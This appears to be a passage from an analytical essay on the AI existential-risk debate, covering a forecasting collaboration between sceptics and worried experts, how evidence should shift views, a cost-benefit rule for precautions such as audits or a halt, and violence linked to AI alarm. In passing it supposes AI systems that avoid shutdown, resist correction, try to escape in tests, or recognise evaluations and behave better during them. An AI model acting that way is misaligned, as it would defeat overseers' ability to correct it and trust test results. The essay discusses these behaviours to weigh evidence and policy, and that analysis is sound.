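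They argued about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The strict definition required either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people alive or kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but machines make all the decisions wouldn't count.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the median worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics' arguments contributed little even to that small convergence, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

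The worried participants and the sceptics could each summarise the other group's best arguments well, so they hadn't simply misunderstood each other. Both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

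Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents when humans arrived. Their argument is close to the inference from human behaviour that Steven Pinker attacks, but it doesn't require an urge to dominate, since people hunted large mammals for food.

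### Why no single discovery would close the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's conclusion. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance and said that such a report would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The median worried participant gave it a 25 per cent chance.

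Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair, the answer would narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. One reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently think there is a 20 per cent chance that she will soon see evidence that would raise her estimate to 1 per cent. If she thought so, she should already put the risk at 0.2 per cent or more.

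The groups also wanted different evidence. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps but said demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. For the worried participants, the most informative questions were more often about progress in alignment research. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether people they respected would change their minds. This could reflect conformity, although Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign that new information had emerged.

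The results give a little support to psychological explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the project, mentions that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines, which may mean they were more conscientious. But the project didn't measure insecurity, and with only 22 participants, the differences could easily be due to chance, or to superforecasters being used to forecasting projects.

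One reader of the summary suggested in a comment that AI safety researchers have a special reason to be biased, since if they are right they may be among the most important people in history. The sceptics had much less to lose by raising their estimates. Another reader suggested an innocent reason for the researchers' long arguments: anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain it, while a sceptic can simply point out that nothing like it has ever happened. Both comments seem right to me, but neither helps us estimate how dangerous AI is.

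### What would count as evidence

Some claims about the other side's motives are impossible to test. The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form* (2026) cites as examples of conspiratorial thinking the belief that companies are building AI to destroy jobs so that citizens will depend on a basic income, and President Trump's claim that warnings about rogue AI are a hoax to help China. The article argues that such beliefs become a problem when people treat evidence against the plot as further proof of it.

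Both sides can make their claims untestable. A critic who blames projection does so if he takes a researcher's denial that he is insecure as proof of how defensive he is. A worried person does so if he takes a badly behaved model as proof that AI is dangerous and a well-behaved one as proof that it is hiding something. Neither result is evidence of danger if he would count both as evidence of it.

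Each observation below could turn out either way. "More likely" and "less likely" show how a reader should revise her view, and the last column marks the observations that bear directly on only one question.

| Observation | Projection explains the fear | The danger is real | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern rises with threats to people's status but not with their knowledge of AI | More likely | No change, though worried people's opinions deserve less weight | Projection only |
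| People's fear stays the same whatever tests find | More likely | No change | Projection only |
| Sceptics become worried after seeing a developer's internal evidence | Less likely, at least for them | More likely | Both |
| More capable systems do harmful things nobody asked for more often | No change | More likely | Danger only |
| More capable systems do such things less often | No change | Less likely | Danger only |
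| Independent teams repeat a worrying result and publish their full instructions to the model | No change | More likely | Danger only |
| Independent teams try to repeat the result and fail | No change | Less likely than it seemed after the original result | Danger only |
| People use AI widely for years without serious harm | No change | Less likely, but perhaps only slightly | Danger only |

The observation about status would support the argument that clever people fear losing their place to machines, but it wouldn't by itself show projection in the strict sense. Fear that never changes in response to tests could also have other causes, such as group loyalty.

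Only the observation about sceptics bears directly on both questions, and it is hard to interpret. A sceptic who spends three months inside an AI company might change her mind because of the evidence or because of her new colleagues. A better test would record what sceptics and worried people each expected to find, then show them the same evidence. If the worried people became calmer, that would be evidence against the danger. METR's November report resembles half of this test, since the findings surprised some of its investigators, but it was about the pace of Anthropic's research, not harm.

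Researchers testing for harmful behaviour would also have to give each model the same tasks, tools and number of attempts, and avoid hinting that they want it to escape. The attack on Hugging Face was a single episode, so it can't show a trend. A more capable model might recognise a test and behave better during it, so researchers should check whether its behaviour is the same in ordinary use.

### Why quiet years prove little

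Years of harmless chatbots are good evidence that chatbots are fairly safe, but they may be poor evidence that a much more capable system would be safe, just as a frozen lake that has held a hundred skaters may not hold a lorry.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible worlds, and AI is dangerous in 100 of them and safe in the other 900. In 50 of the dangerous worlds, the danger grows gradually, with a 90 per cent chance of serious harm within the first ten years. In the other 50, AI does no harm until it passes some level of ability that no system has reached yet.

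If ten years pass without serious harm, 5 of the gradual worlds remain, along with all 50 threshold worlds and all 900 safe ones. The chance of danger falls from 10 per cent to 55 in 955, or about 6 per cent. Another fifty years without serious harm would barely lower it further, because the threshold worlds look exactly like the safe ones as long as AI stays below the threshold.

This reasoning is correct, but it also makes it easy to avoid admitting a mistake, because each time a new model turns out to be harmless, people can say the threshold must be a little higher. Those who believe in a threshold should therefore say in advance roughly where it is and what they expect to see just below it. If they expect systems near the threshold to resist correction increasingly often, and those systems don't, they should lower their estimate.

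The evidence may not arrive before the danger does, so people also need a way to decide what to do while they still disagree.

### A threshold for caution

The worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before a precaution is worth taking. This holds even for disasters that haven't happened yet, which is why people buy smoke alarms for houses that have never burned down. Some critics still think it is premature to act on a danger from AI that nobody has observed. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), an article about assessing extreme risks, quotes a Washington Post piece that called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk".

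A simple rule makes this exact. A precaution pays, on average, when

probability of the disaster × effectiveness of the precaution × loss from the disaster > cost of the precaution.

Effectiveness here means the share of the risk that the precaution removes. Suppose a precaution costs 1, the disaster would cost 1,000, and the precaution removes 10 per cent of the risk. If the disaster were certain, the precaution would save 100 on average. It therefore breaks even when the probability of disaster is 1 per cent, and anyone who thinks the probability is higher should want it.

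People who disagree about the probability can therefore still agree about the precaution. Someone at 2 per cent and someone at 40 per cent are both above the threshold, and they don't have to settle their argument first. The threshold depends on the precaution, though, as these invented figures show for a loss of 1,000:

| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth it if the probability is above |
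|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | 0.05 | 5% | 0.1% |
| The precaution in the text | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| A long halt to AI development | 50 | 50% | 10% |

With these figures, the median worried participant in the adversarial collaboration, who ended at 20 per cent, should support all three. The median sceptic, at 0.12 per cent, should only just support the audits and should oppose the halt.

One of the sceptics thought that governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance that 60 per cent of humanity will die just as they would to a 25 per cent chance, because both are "too damn high". That is right for a precaution with few drawbacks, but the figures in the table justify a halt at 25 per cent and not at 1 per cent.

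### Objections to the arithmetic

An obvious objection is that the numbers would have to be guesses. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* (2022), which compares AI with solar flares, super-volcanoes and pandemics, found no estimates of what it would cost to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe or how much good that would do.

The adversarial collaboration produced some figures that look like estimates of effectiveness. The median worried participant put the risk at 9 per cent if there were a six-month pause by 2030 and about 22 per cent if there weren't. But participants were mostly forecasting what a world with a pause would be like in general, rather than what the pause itself would do. A world that managed to agree on a pause would probably be more careful in other ways too. (Whether the government required testing before release made no difference to the median estimate in either group.)

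Even without good numbers, the rule shows what someone has to believe to hold their position. A person who opposes a $1 million audit because the risk is too small can work out how small it would have to be. The least certain figure may be the measure's effectiveness, which could even be negative. If one country halted AI development and less careful developers elsewhere took the lead, the halt might increase the risk, in which case no probability of disaster would justify it.

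A halt would also delay whatever good AI might do. Suppose it held back for five years a drug that would have saved 100,000 lives a year, so that 500,000 people died. If the risk is the sceptics' 0.12 per cent and the disaster would kill eight billion people, a halt that removed 5 per cent of the risk would save 480,000 lives on average, slightly fewer than the delay would lose. A halt that removed half of the risk would save 4.8 million, so even a sceptic might support it.

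This result differs from the table, where the sceptic should oppose a halt, because the table assumes a halt does a twentieth as much harm as the disaster, while 500,000 deaths are a tiny fraction of eight billion. A halt would do many other kinds of harm, and people will disagree about how to compare them with extinction. Much of the argument about halting AI is therefore about how much harm a halt would do and whether it would work, as well as how likely the disaster is.

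The opposite worry is that the loss can become so large that its probability hardly matters. If we count everyone who might ever live, extinction might mean the loss of a trillion lives or more, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of it seems to justify enormous sacrifices. Anyone who could describe a bad enough disaster could demand the same sacrifices. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* (2025) discusses this problem as "Pascal's mugging", a term it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. It argues that before such a calculation sways us, we should at least be confident that the probability isn't below some minimum, and we should look for other dangers that score as highly.

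The sceptics' median of 0.12 per cent, about 1 in 800, isn't tiny in this sense. People routinely take precautions against less likely things. But the sceptics' final estimates ranged from 2 per cent down to one in a million, so some of them would reject even 0.12 per cent as too high. Persuading the most sceptical takes an argument about AI, since making the disaster sound bigger won't help.

### The harm that alarm can do

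Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It bounced off and nobody was hurt, according to Metro Weekly's *Sam Altman’s Home Firebombed, Then Shot At Days Later* (2026). Less than two hours later, police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters. They say he was carrying kerosene and a document containing threats to kill AI executives and investors and a warning that AI would wipe out humanity.

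He faces charges including attempted murder and arson, according to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*. At his July court appearance, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing and more came out about his mental state, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports. No court had convicted him by then.

He had published essays about AI online. The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes one in which he argued that more advanced civilisations have often conquered less advanced ones. He asked why anyone would build AI knowing this, and answered that "a few insecure men at the top decided so". So people on both sides of the argument explain AI in terms of someone's insecurity.

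In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that talk of an AI apocalypse may be making anti-tech violence worse. People who think the end is near may tolerate more risk and feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She compares this to the Islamic State's use of apocalyptic ideas to create urgency. She also mentions the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it.

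These cases show that a few people who feared AI have turned to violence or allegedly done so, but not how much the warnings contributed. Someone already inclined to violence might have found another cause. Organisations that campaign about AI risk have tried to discourage violence. A moderator at PauseAI, a group that protests against the development of advanced AI, had warned the accused man that the group would ban him if he called for violence, and both PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. Still, a warning that reaches 100 million people could lead to a death even if very few of them respond with violence.

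None of this is evidence that the warnings are false. Altman, who had more reason than most to resent them, wrote after the attack that much of the criticism of his industry comes from "sincere concern" about what is at stake, while asking people to calm their language and tactics. The harm should be weighed in deciding how to act, but it comes mainly from how people give warnings. Someone who says "I think there is a 10 per cent chance, this is why, and these are the laws I want" gives listeners something to do other than despair or turn to violence.

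### Starting with audits

Governments can require outside audits without first convincing the public that everyone might die. A long halt would probably need much wider alarm to win support, so it would cause more of the harms Abrams describes. It would also delay useful technology.

Audits are also cheap by the industry's standards. Anthropic's reported $1 billion contract with Accenture, for example, is about 0.1 per cent of what it has committed to spend on computing. An auditor with access to unreleased models could produce evidence by checking whether harmful behaviour grows with capability, repeating a developer's experiments and publishing the instructions. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said these demonstrations would change their minds, and reassuring results should calm the people who are worried.

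But an audit that changes nothing is not worth even a small expense. If the auditor depends on the developer for future work, or the developer can hide the most important findings and release the model anyway, the audit may not reduce the risk at all, and could even increase it by making people feel safe.

Audits would be more useful if everyone agreed beforehand how to respond to the results. For instance, if two independent teams found a model trying to avoid correction during ordinary tasks, a law could require its developer to stop training more capable models until it could show that it had fixed the problem. Sceptics who think this will never happen should expect the rule to burden developers very little, while worried people would get a halt when it is most likely to help.

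This would work only if the warning signs came before the disaster and left enough time to act. LeCun expects them to, because he thinks AI will improve gradually and people will correct its failures as they appear. Yampolskiy thinks the first serious failure could leave no chance to correct it, and someone who agrees with him has a reason to want the halt before the auditors find anything.
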